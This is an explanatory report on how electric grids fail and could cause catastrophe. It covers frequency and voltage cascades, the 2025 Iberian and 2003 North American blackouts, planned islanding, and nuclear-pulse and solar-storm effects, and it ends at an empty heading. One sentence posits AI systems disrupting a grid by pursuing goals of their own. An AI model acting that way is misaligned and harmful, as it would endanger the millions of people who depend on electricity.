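# Power grid failure as a route to catastrophe, and what AI changes

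## What keeps a power grid running, and what would count as catastrophe

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that delivers electricity to homes and businesses. Most essential services in a modern country depend on it. In the US, all sixteen critical infrastructure sectors rely on electricity, as Knake notes in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a planning memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. Grids fail often, usually briefly and over a small area. People who study catastrophic risk worry about a much rarer event, in which a solar storm, a nuclear explosion, a cyberattack or an AI system takes down a large grid, the power stays off for weeks, and water, food, medicine and industrial safety systems fail in turn. The mechanisms that keep a grid running on an ordinary day also affect how far a failure spreads,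 so judging how likely such an event is requires some knowledge of how they work.

### From the generator to the customer

Power plants produce alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Its voltage is typically 10,000 to 25,000 volts, and transformers raise this to between 230,000 and 765,000 volts for the long-distance lines. The same power needs less current at a higher voltage, and heating in a wire rises with the square of the current, so doubling the voltage cuts the energy lost as heat to a quarter. These voltages come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into an outage that affected an area with about 50 million people.

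High-voltage lines meet at substations. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a substation can contain switches, protection and control equipment, voltage regulators, capacitors, and transformers that step the voltage up or down. Near towns, substations lower the voltage, and distribution wires carry the power along streets. Most American homes receive it at 120 and 240 volts, while some large factories take it at 12,000 volts or more.

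Engineers call the large generators and high-voltage lines the bulk power system, as opposed to the local distribution wires. A car that hits a pole cuts power to a neighbourhood, but a fault on the bulk power system can cut power to several states. The bulk power system also contains the equipment that takes longest to replace, above all its large power transformers, which are custom-built and can weigh hundreds of tonnes.

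The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) counts more than 7,300 power plants, nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage lines and 145 million customers. A customer is a metered account, often a whole household, so outage counts in customers understate the number of people affected. In the 48 contiguous states, the lines form three interconnections (Eastern, Western and Texas), and all the generators within each one run in sync. Only a few direct-current ties connect the three.

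Utilities connect their grids because a large network gives power several routes and lets neighbours help when a power plant goes offline. Connecting also exposes them to distant faults. On the evening of 17 November 2026, more than 35,000 customers in Panama lost power for four minutes, and the distributor blamed a trip on the link between Mexico and Guatemala, several countries away, according to The Rio Times' *Panama Power Cut Hits 307,000 Customers* (2026).

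No single body runs the American grid. Utilities own some power plants, independent companies own others, and some big industrial customers have their own. Organisations called balancing authorities, most of them utilities, match supply to demand in real time, each within its own territory. The Energy Information Administration counted 36 in the Eastern Interconnection, 37 in the Western and one in Texas. Above the balancing authorities, reliability coordinators watch over wider regions.

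The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the bulk power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them for the United States. These standards were voluntary in 2003. The Task Force's most important recommendation was that Congress make them binding, and they are now binding. However, Knake points out that federal cybersecurity requirements do not cover local distribution and that the states regulate it unevenly.

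### Why supply has to match demand at every moment

Electricity moves at close to the speed of light, and when the Task Force wrote in 2004, nobody could store it economically in large quantities. Batteries have since loosened that limit somewhat, but generators still produce most electricity at the instant customers use it. Operators also can't direct its flow the way valves direct water. Current divides among all the paths open to it, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). If three identical parallel lines carry 300 megawatts each and one disconnects, the other two will almost at once carry about 450 megawatts each, even if that exceeds their safe limits.

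Operators judge the overall balance between supply and demand by the grid's frequency. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) compares an interconnection to one large machine in which all the generators work together. The frequency is the speed of that machine, normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America. It rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when supply runs short.

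When a plant drops out, customers go on drawing power, and for the first moments the missing energy comes out of the spinning rotors of the generators that remain. Engineers call this store of energy inertia. Conservation of energy gives the initial rate of fall:

rate of fall (hertz per second) = f × P / (2 × E)

Here f is the normal frequency, P the missing power and E the energy stored in all the rotors. If a 60-hertz grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds stored in its rotors suddenly loses 1 gigawatt of supply, its frequency begins to fall at 0.3 hertz per second. With half the stored energy, the frequency would fall twice as fast, leaving every later defence half the time to act.

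Those defences act in sequence, fastest first. Electric motors slow down and draw a little less power. Governors, the speed controls on most generators, raise output automatically. Over the following minutes, control systems and human operators call on reserves until the frequency is back to normal. If the frequency falls too far before then, automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers so that the rest of the grid survives. Engineers accept these outages because large swings in frequency cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, and an unchecked fall can end in total collapse.

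On the morning of that same day in November 2026, a unit at Panama's Gatún power plant tripped, the state grid company reported. Automatic protection cut off more than 307,000 customers, and the distributors restored their power within nine to thirteen minutes.

Voltage varies from place to place and shows the condition of a particular area, whereas frequency is nearly uniform across an interconnection and shows whether supply and demand are balanced across the whole of it. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that does no net work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power and can carry it only a short distance, so a region with enough total generation can still suffer a voltage collapse if it lacks a nearby supply of reactive power. Low voltage also damages motors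 and disrupts electronics, while high voltage can break down insulation and cause arcs.

### Relays, and the rule of surviving one loss

A protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate danger. The danger is usually a short circuit, which can happen when a hot line sags into a tree. Current then surges and voltage drops, and the relay can disconnect the line in less than a tenth of a second, before the surge ruins equipment.

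The most common type of relay on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A line's impedance grows with its length, so the result indicates how far away the fault is. The relay acts in three zones. In the first, it opens the breaker without delay for a fault on the nearest 80% of its line. In the second, it opens the breaker after a short delay for a fault anywhere on the line or slightly past its end. The third zone has the longest delay and reaches well beyond the line, as a backup in case other relays fail.

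The method's weakness is that a severe overload can produce the same readings as a short circuit. If voltage falls by a tenth while current doubles, Z drops to 45% of its earlier value. In 2003 many of the key lines disconnected because backup zones responded to overloads as if they were short circuits, and the Task Force concluded that this widened and sped up the blackout. Within minutes more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants were off.

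Relays can make a blackout wider but shorter. When they disconnect a healthy line or generator, more people may lose power, but the equipment stays intact and operators can switch it on again. Without relays, some blackouts would start out smaller but leave burnt-out machinery behind. Relays therefore probably reduce the risk of catastrophe, since a wide outage of a day kills far fewer people than one that lasts until factories have built new transformers.

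Operators also follow the N-1 criterion, a planning rule that requires the system to withstand the loss of its most important generator or line at any time without further failures. After such a loss, they have at most thirty minutes to prepare for the next one. Some dense cities are protected against two simultaneous losses. The rule works well against breakdowns that happen one at a time, but it gives much less assurance against several at once, which a storm or an attacker can cause.

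### Four scales of harm

Blackouts vary in size by many orders of magnitude. One way to compare them is by person-hours of outage, the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they are without it.

The smallest failure is a local outage, caused by a broken pole or a lightning strike. Many local outages at once can affect a large number of customers, as IBTimes UK's *Thanksgiving Blackouts Leave Over 600,000 Customers Without Power* (2026) reported after a single spell of storms in the United States. Weather is the main cause of recorded outages. According to Knake, forty-one weather events cut power to 5.2 million American customers in 2016, while utilities reported three cyber incidents to the Department of Energy, none of which affected a customer.

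The next class is the regional blackout, which spreads through the bulk power system and lasts for hours. On 26 November 2026, two 500,000-volt lines in northern Brazil switched off, and the city of Manaus and the whole state of Roraima went dark, with a loss of 2,027 megawatts. The Rio Times' *Manaus and Roraima Lose Power as Lines Trip* (2026) reported that the grid operator began restoring supply after 29 minutes and that the cause was still unknown. The 2003 blackout is at the upper end of this class. It cut off 61,800 megawatts and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. Knake writes that it left fifty million people without power for four days, but the Task Force says only that some parts of the United States waited four days. The total was therefore lower than the 4.8 billion person-hours that Knake's description implies.

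A blackout that lasts weeks and affects tens of millions of people is a different kind of event, because backup fuel and stored supplies run out in many places. Thirty million people without power for three weeks comes to about 15 billion person-hours. Analysis of blackouts this large in the United States rests mostly on scenarios. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, imagined a cyberattack on generators that cuts off power to 93 million people in fifteen states and the District of Columbia. As Knake summarises it, the attack costs $243 billion and raises death rates only slightly. He mentions darker scenarios of hunger, failed sanitation and social collapse, but thinks utilities could restore most areas within days of a large attack, though he expects some to stay dark for up to several weeks. This is an informed judgement, and he gives no model of the repair work to support it.

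A global catastrophe is larger still. In 2022, Congress defined global catastrophic risk in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The law reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that end in human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal by Bostrom and Cirkovic that a disaster should count as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars.

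The financial loss in the Lloyd's scenario is about one-fortieth of that threshold. The scenario would reach the threshold for deaths only if more than one in ten of the 93 million people without power died. An event can also meet one definition without meeting the other. A blackout that killed ten million people in one country would meet the numerical one, but it might not set back civilization worldwide, and the electrical failure itself would stop at the borders of the interconnection.

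In the American statute, Congress named the systemic failure of critical infrastructure as one of the consequences that make a threat catastrophic. Its examples of such threats are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. The grid has no separate entry, which makes sense if grid collapse is mainly a way for other hazards to harm a great many people. In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke introduces the Department of Homeland Security's first assessment under this mandate.

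### The chain from a disturbance to mass death

A grid failure becomes a catastrophe only if five things happen in sequence: something disturbs the grid, the disturbance spreads over a wide area, the power stays off for a long time, services that depend on electricity fail, and people die in very large numbers as a result.

Any of these steps may not happen, and most incidents end at the first or second. *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) describes a review by NERC and the federal regulator, which found that better preparation and transfers of power between regions helped operators avoid any planned blackouts during the bitter cold of early 2026. In Panama, the protection system contained the loss of a plant by cutting off some customers. The 2003 blackout spread widely but stopped after reaching about a tenth of the Eastern Interconnection's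 load, and it ended in days. In Manaus, the mobile phone network, which depends on the grid, faltered in parts of the city almost at once, but power began to return within half an hour.

The chance of the whole sequence is the chance of a disturbance multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the steps before it. Suppose, for illustration, that a disturbance has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of the four later steps. Then one disturbance in 10,000 ends in catastrophe. But the earlier steps matter because one cause can act on several steps together. An attacker who blacks out a region may go on to obstruct the repairs, and if that makes both wide spread and long duration nearly certain, the figure rises to about one in 100. A long record of short blackouts is therefore good evidence about accidents but much weaker evidence about a cause that would act on several steps at once.

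The causes of grid failure fall into three groups. The first is natural events and accidents, including storms, solar activity, equipment failure and operator error. The second is human attackers, who can choose the time and place, hit several points at once and attack again. In *Weathering the Storm*, a study of the American grid in a war with China, Stockton (2026) notes that past cascading failures, including those in the northeastern United States in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, happened without an attack, and he considers attackers who delay restoration for weeks. Such attackers may use AI as a tool, and he expects it to help them create and spread disruptions. The third group is AI systems that disrupt a grid without any person intending it, either because they pursue goals of their own or because they malfunction while controlling equipment.

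Knake argues that a successful cyberattack on the American grid would take months of planning and a team with a broad range of skills, which makes states the likely culprits. Whether AI reduces these requirements matters a great deal for the risk of attacks but is irrelevant to solar storms.

Once a grid failure is under way, its cause matters less. When a large plant disconnects, the frequency falls at the same rate whether ice, malware or an AI agent tripped it, and the same reserves and load shedding have to stop the fall. Crews who have practised restarting a dead grid are useful after any blackout. But an intelligent adversary can also attack the defences themselves. Stockton warns that attackers may disrupt the sensors and data links that operators rely on to see a cascade coming. Knake notes that a utility that spends more on cybersecurity may have less money for trimming trees or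 burying lines, which protect against weather, the threat its customers are nearly certain to face. He particularly values the ability to run the grid by hand, with a drill every year.

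## How one fault becomes a regional blackout

Most faults on the bulk power system stay local. A relay opens a breaker, the current takes other paths, and few customers notice. In a cascading failure, each disconnection overloads or destabilises other equipment, which then disconnects too. Cascades spread mainly through falling frequency or loss of voltage control, and large blackouts usually involve both.

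### Falling frequency

Engineers usually write the energy stored in a grid's rotors as H·S. S is the combined rating of the generators, and H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the rotors could supply full power from their stored energy alone. The initial rate of change is then

df/dt = f0·ΔP / (2·H·S)

where df/dt is in hertz per second, f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is the gap between supply and demand.

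If a 50-hertz system with 30 gigawatts of generators and an H of 3 seconds loses 2 gigawatts, its frequency begins to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 3 × 30), or about 0.56 hertz per second. At that rate it would reach 49 hertz in 1.8 seconds. Doubling the inertia would halve the rate and double the time to 3.6 seconds. Governors and reserves would slow the fall, so the real times would be longer, provided that nothing else disconnected.

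Automatic load shedding is the last defence. Relays at substations measure the frequency and, without instruction from a control room, disconnect blocks of customers at successively lower thresholds, so a small shortfall cuts power to few homes. But the disconnected demand must roughly match the missing power, and the relays must disconnect it before the generators reach their own low-frequency limits.

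In part of the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, the shortfall was too large for load shedding to stop the frequency from dropping. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, an overloaded 220,000-volt line disconnected and the area's two remaining connections tripped. The area became an electrical island with a large imbalance between generation and load, and it collapsed immediately. The *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Report*, by WECC, which oversees grid reliability in the American West, describes a similar sequence in which load shedding operated but an island still collapsed, too fast for anyone to intervene. Customers lost power for hours. Frequency across the Western Interconnection as a whole fell only to 59.758 hertz and recovered within about six minutes.

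Operators can also shed load by hand when they see a shortage coming. In February 2021, severe cold disabled gas wells, pipelines and power plants across Texas, and operators cut off a huge number of customers. Stockton credits them with preventing a total blackout of the Texas interconnection, but acknowledges that load shedding on this scale causes massive economic losses and threatens public safety.

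### Voltage that falls or rises too far

A transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current. A heavily loaded line is therefore a net consumer, which lowers the voltage, and a lightly loaded line is a net producer, which raises it.

When voltage drops, many machines draw more current to do the same work. The extra current makes the lines consume more reactive power, which can lower the voltage further. Nearby generators can supply reactive power up to a limit, but once they reach it, the voltage falls faster.

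Overvoltage can also disconnect one generator after another. Surplus reactive power raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose. High voltage can damage insulation, so protective relays disconnect generators when the voltage passes a set level. If a disconnected generator was absorbing reactive power, the voltage rises further and the next generator reaches its limit.

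Cutting off customers helps when frequency is falling, but it can make overvoltage worse. NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss* describes a line fault after which customers' own equipment disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. Frequency rose, and voltage rose rapidly because less power was flowing through the lines, but neither reached a dangerous level. A grid that is short of generation and already has high voltage is harder to protect, because cutting off customers relieves the shortage but raises the voltage further.

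### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

This happened in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators and regulators, and its two leaders were from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect.

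Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts that morning, and solar and wind output were normal for the season, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's analysis of the final report. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the system met the N-1 criterion all morning by the operators' calculations. But voltages had been growing more variable since about nine o'clock.

Then the grid began to oscillate, with power swinging back and forth along the lines. The first episode lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 cycles per second. The panel traced it to power converters in one area of southern Spain. These are the electronics that link solar plants and similar sources to the grid. In the second episode, from 12:19 to 12:22, large regions of the European grid swung against each other at about 0.2 cycles per second, a pattern engineers already knew well.

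Following their agreed procedure, Spanish and French operators cut exports and reconnected transmission lines inside Spain. At 12:11 they also switched the direct-current link to France to a constant export of 1,000 megawatts (*The Iberian Blackout*, 2025). The oscillations died down, but these measures left many lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:26, seven minutes before the collapse, the operators asked for more conventional generators in the south to help control the voltage.

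The voltage was still below 420,000 volts when the last phase began, at 12:32.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| from 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, small wind and solar units by another 208 MW; voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW of solar |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
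| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout |

The Granada trip shows how little margin there was. The transformer's overvoltage protection acted on its 220,000-volt side while the 400,000-volt grid was at 417,900 volts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. That is below even the stricter 420,000-volt limit that applies elsewhere in Europe.

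Until 12:33:19 the problem was high voltage. After that the peninsula also had too little generation, and its frequency fell. Load shedding started as designed, cutting off pumps and then ordinary customers, but it failed. Meanwhile the direct-current link kept exporting power to France because operators had set it to constant output. Voltage in Spain exceeded 110% of its nominal value for only 16 seconds, and Europe's incident scale requires more than 30 seconds for a voltage violation. According to the part of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the earlier oscillations had not met the scale's criteria either.

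Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900, all the demand on both mainland grids. Restoration began quickly because the neighbouring countries still had power. According to PAC World's chronology, operators re-energised a line from France at 12:44 and the link from Morocco at 13:04. Attempts to restart several Spanish regions from local plants failed, and those regions had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Operators restored Portugal's transmission grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse. Local supply took somewhat longer, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that 99.95% of demand had been restored by 07:00.

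Even if all of the nearly 60 million inhabitants had been without power for 16 hours, the outage would have totaled just under one billion person-hours. That is about a fifteenth of the total for 30 million people without power for three weeks.

### The causes that the panel named

The panel found several weaknesses that let the voltage get out of control, rather than a single root cause. Most of them were in how plants and equipment responded to the voltage.

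Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a constant ratio to their output. A plant that absorbs 20 units at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, regardless of voltage. When these plants reduced output at 12:32, they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

Conventional plants were supposed to regulate voltage, and some did it badly. Spanish rules required them to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large generators did not. The rules set no standard for how fast plants had to respond and no financial penalty for noncompliance.

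Shunt reactors could have absorbed more of the surplus, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pushing the voltage down, and reconnecting them required a decision and manual switching. Spain also let its 400,000-volt grid run at up to 435,000 volts, the level at which some generators were allowed to disconnect. Other plants disconnected at voltages that the rules required them to withstand. Digital Substation counts at least ten such disconnections.

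Rooftop solar made the problem worse because many small systems switched themselves off as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control them. pv magazine reports that gaps in the data prevented the panel from establishing why some generators disconnected. ENTSO-E's chair, Damian Cortinas, said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings indicated a cyberattack, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says*.

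The N-1 criterion requires a grid to withstand the loss of any single component. It did not reveal the risk of this cascade, because the cascade came from many plants reacting to the same voltage in the same way within seconds of each other.

### What the findings mean for renewables

Euronews (2026) reported that the blackout revived an argument about Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The panel found that wind and solar plants contributed to the blackout. Their fixed power factor amplified the voltage swings, many of the plants disconnected during the cascade, and converters drove the first oscillation. But the panel also faulted conventional plants, and it did not conclude that Spain had too much renewable energy. It did not assign legal responsibility, which was outside its purpose.

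According to the panel's final report, the loss of reactive power absorption by solar and wind plants helped to drive the voltage up. That is hard to reconcile with *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*, in the solar trade outlet PV Tech, which took the panel's interim report of October 2025 to mean that solar and wind neither started nor accelerated the sequence. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) makes a better case for renewables. Renewable plants can regulate voltage, but Spain had not required them to. Red Eléctrica had noticed the shortfall and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. Spain changed the rules on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout.

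More reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade. Low inertia was another early explanation, but when the panel simulated the event with much more inertia, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe, because the disconnections too quickly weakened the forces that hold generators in step.

Additional conventional plants could still have helped, because a gas plant that does its job brings voltage control as well as inertia. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from an American research institute, reports that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. EPRI also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review,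 so its emphasis on the grid operator's choices calls for some caution. Still, its data fit the panel's main finding that the grid needed more equipment that responded to voltage, whether it belonged to gas plants, solar farms or the grid operator.

The panel therefore recommends that generators adjust reactive power to the voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain keep its grid between 380,000 and 420,000 volts. It asks operators to check generators' protection settings and to also require small solar systems to stay connected when the voltage is high. It also wants defence plans that react to fast changes in voltage, since existing plans mostly act only after the frequency falls. The technology for all this already exists, but the recommendations are voluntary and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

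### The slower failure of 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 took hours to develop. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force dates the first deterioration in Ohio to 12:15. The local utility's computer failures began at 14:14, and between 15:05 and 15:57 it lost three 345,000-volt lines because of overgrown trees. The control room's alarm system had stopped working, so operators did not grasp how fragile their grid had become. They therefore did not disconnect some customers around Cleveland during that hour, which might have relieved the remaining lines.

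After another major line tripped at 16:05:57, the failures came faster. Lines overloaded, voltage sagged, and backup relays responded to the overloads as if they were short circuits. By 16:10:45 the Northeast had separated from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, and then broke into several islands.

The direct causes were nearly opposite, with overloaded lines and low voltage in Ohio and lightly loaded lines and high voltage in Spain. Both grids were short of reactive power control, and in both, the protection that saved equipment also spread the disturbance. The 2003 blackout cut off almost twice as much load and took longer to repair. More than two million customers in Michigan waited over 48 hours for power, according to Stockton, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. In both cases the last stage was too fast for people to act. Better monitoring could have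 helped more in Ohio, where there was an hour's warning, than in Spain, where operators knew about the high voltage but could not lower it fast enough.

### Why large interconnections contain most failures and spread a few

Much of the appeal of a large grid is that its frequency falls more slowly when a plant fails. If the 30-gigawatt system from the earlier example is part of a 300-gigawatt interconnection with the same H in the frequency formula, losing 2 gigawatts lowers the frequency at 0.056 hertz per second, a tenth of the earlier rate. Reserves across the whole network have time to respond, and most customers never notice the failure. If a region does black out, its neighbours can supply it with power. France was doing so for Spain within eleven minutes, and in 2003 the unaffected part of the Eastern Interconnection did the same for the Northeast.

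The same lines also carry disturbances. A region that suddenly runs short of power draws more from its neighbours, and if the lines between them overload and trip, the flow shifts to other lines. Generators hundreds of kilometres apart can also swing against each other, as they did before the Iberian collapse. How far a cascade spreads depends largely on where it meets a part of the grid strong enough to absorb it, or a boundary where relays cut the connection. In 2025 that boundary was near the Pyrenees, where protective devices kept the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe, as T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* notes. The rest of the continent had no significant disturbance.

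Interconnection prevents many small and medium outages, but it also makes possible a failure larger than any isolated grid could have. Outage statistics are therefore a poor guide to the worst case.

### Planned islands

In his July 2026 study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Stockton recommends that the United States prepare to split its three interconnections into multistate islands in an emergency, before a cascade reaches them. The country would still have the benefits of interconnection in peacetime. He would draw the boundaries around existing balancing authorities, which have the staff and legal powers to match supply to demand. Large islands would contain the water utilities, hospitals and ports that depend on one another. He considers microgrids, which are local grids with their own generators, too small for this and too expensive to build everywhere.

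The hardest decision is when to separate the grid. If operators wait until emergency measures are visibly failing, they may have only seconds to act, and an attacker may have blinded their sensors. Stockton suggests that the president could order separation based on intelligence that an attack is imminent, in phases that begin with preparation. He acknowledges that the warning may come too late, or that an adversary may fake an attack to trick the country into splitting its own grid.

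He concedes other drawbacks too. Separated utilities can't import power to cover a shortage. California and a few other regions would never have enough generation for all their customers, so managers would have to serve critical facilities first and leave many people without power. He thinks separation would almost certainly cause economic losses and deaths, and he wants legal protection for the operators who carry it out. Islanding also wouldn't stop malware, which travels between utilities over data networks. He claims only that islanding may be the least bad option when the alternative is an interconnection-wide blackout that attackers prolong for weeks.

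The Czech and Wyoming islands formed by accident and collapsed, which is some evidence for planning islands in advance. A planned island could start with its generation and load in balance. It would still have less inertia than the whole interconnection, so losing one plant would lower its frequency faster, and an attacker who knew the boundaries could target the generators inside. Stockton's plan looks most useful against a cascade that begins far away, and less useful against an enemy who can strike every island at once.

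### Can a cascade alone cause a long outage?

In past blackouts, relays seem to have mostly protected equipment from the extreme swings of a cascade. Spain and Portugal restored their grids within a day, which would have been impossible if the collapse had destroyed many large transformers. In 2003 some places went without power for days, but mainly because generators had to restart and power had to arrive from outside.

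Even without widespread damage, an outage could last a long time if restarting the grid goes badly. Bill Magness, who ran the Texas grid operator in 2021, estimated that recovering from a total blackout there could take weeks, or longer depending on conditions. Stockton expects the larger Eastern and Western interconnections to take many more weeks. Both are expert guesses, because no one has restarted an entire American interconnection without outside power. The Iberian recovery is some evidence against them, since Spain and Portugal both had power back within a day. But Spain could draw power from France and Morocco, while Texas has only a few direct-current ties to its neighbours. The cold that nearly brought down the Texas grid had also disabled the state's gas supply.

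A cascade by itself would therefore most plausibly cause an outage of hours or days. An outage usually lasts weeks only if no neighboring grid has power, the plants have no fuel, an attacker keeps interrupting the restart, or equipment is physically destroyed. Losing equipment would prolong an outage the most. Stockton estimates that if drones destroyed many large transformers, critical substations could stay out of service for many weeks or even months.

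## Nuclear electromagnetic pulses and solar storms

A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere and a severe solar storm can each disturb a whole region's grid within minutes. Either might also damage large power transformers, which would extend a blackout from days to weeks or longer. The explosion produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), while the storm causes a geomagnetic disturbance, a change in the Earth's magnetic field. Both drive slowly changing currents through long power lines, but a HEMP also includes a much faster pulse that can damage electronics. Specialists mostly agree on this physics but disagree about how much equipment a HEMP would destroy, and therefore how long the power would stay off.

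### Three pulses from one explosion

Engineers divide a HEMP by timing into E1, E2 and E3. E1 begins when the weapon emits gamma rays in the first millionth of a second. These rays knock electrons out of air molecules in a layer roughly 30 kilometres up (Humphreys, 2022, *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats*, Congressional Research Service). The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, and because so many of them move together, they radiate a powerful radio pulse. The pulse reaches everything in the line of sight of the explosion, which can include much of a continent, though its strength varies widely within that area. It damages electronics directly or through attached cables, which act as antennas and carry voltage surges inside.

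E2 follows, and resembles the field of a nearby lightning strike spread over a much wider area. Utilities already protect high-voltage equipment against lightning, so most researchers worry little about E2. Humphreys notes, however, that E1 may first damage the protective equipment.

E3 begins when the fireball, a large ball of hot, electrically conducting gas, expands and pushes the Earth's magnetic field aside. Engineers call this phase the blast. Later, in the phase they call the heave, a heated patch of the upper atmosphere rises and drags the field lines with it. The changing magnetic field induces a weak electric field in the ground.

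Most of the values below are from *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, a November 2020 status report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members are mainly utilities.

| Pulse | Duration | Peak field | Equipment most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than a millionth of a second | 50 kV/m | Relays, control systems, communications, insulators on local lines |
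| E2 | About a millionth to a hundredth of a second | 0.1 kV/m | Little on the high-voltage grid; effects on local lines are less certain |
| E3 | One second to several minutes | Tens of V/km | Large transformers on long lines |

An E3 field of 50 volts per kilometre is 0.05 volts per metre, a million times weaker than the peak of E1. E3 is still dangerous because it lasts for minutes and its effect adds up along lines hundreds of kilometres long. E1 rises in 2.5 billionths of a second and delivers only about a tenth of a joule per square metre, which is far too little to heat a transformer, but the voltage it induces can destroy a microchip.

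As US energy secretary, Brouillette (2021) used *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks for Use in Assessing Susceptibilities* to set reference fields for civilian testing. They are 50 kV/m for E1, 100 V/m for E2, and 80 and 50 V/km for the blast and heave phases of E3. These values are twice what the Department of Energy then believed an attacker could produce, to allow for model errors and future weapons. Brouillette added that they are not standards that equipment must meet.

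### From a field in the ground to a saturated transformer

A solar storm has a similar effect to a nuclear electromagnetic pulse but a different cause. The Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas, and when the cloud strikes the Earth's magnetic field, it strengthens and shifts electric currents in the upper atmosphere. These currents change the magnetic field at the surface, which induces an electric field in the ground. The electric field is stronger where the rock conducts poorly.

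Many high-voltage lines connect to the earth through the transformers at each end. The line, the transformer windings and the ground therefore form a loop, and the electric field drives a current around it. Engineers call this a geomagnetically induced current. For a straight line that runs parallel to a uniform field,

V = E × L and I = V / R

where E is the field, L the length of the line and R the resistance of the loop. A field of 8 V/km along 100 kilometres gives 800 volts, and if the total resistance is 8 ohms, the current is 100 amperes. The line's three phases share it, at about 33 amperes each. At Brouillette's 50 V/km the same line would carry 625 amperes, or 208 per phase. Real lines bend and real fields vary, so EPRI's models cut each line into sections of 10 kilometres and add up the voltages.

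The current changes so slowly that it is close to direct current, which transformers handle poorly. Normally, the magnetic flux in a transformer's iron core swings equally in both directions, and designers make the core just large enough for this swing. A direct current shifts the whole swing to one side. Once per cycle, the core then saturates, meaning it can hold hardly any more flux, and the winding draws a large spike of current until the swing reverses.

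A saturated transformer consumes much more reactive power, which lowers the voltage around it, and this happens to many transformers across a region at once. The current spikes also contain harmonics (currents at multiples of the grid's frequency), which can make protective relays disconnect healthy equipment. Magnetic flux also leaks out of the core and heats the windings and steel parts nearby.

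Whether the heat ruins the transformer depends on how long the current flows. EPRI models the temperature rise of the hottest spot with an equation that, for a constant current, reduces to

temperature rise = K × I × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here K describes the transformer's design, t is the time since the current began, and τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the part heats up. A part with a time constant of five minutes reaches only a third of its final temperature rise after two minutes, but practically all of it after half an hour. A solar storm can continue for hours or days, so it can do damage with a much weaker field than E3's.

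If the voltage collapses before the transformers overheat, they lose their alternating current, saturation ends and they start to cool. A quick blackout may therefore save the equipment needed to restart the grid.

### What happened in 1962 and in past storms

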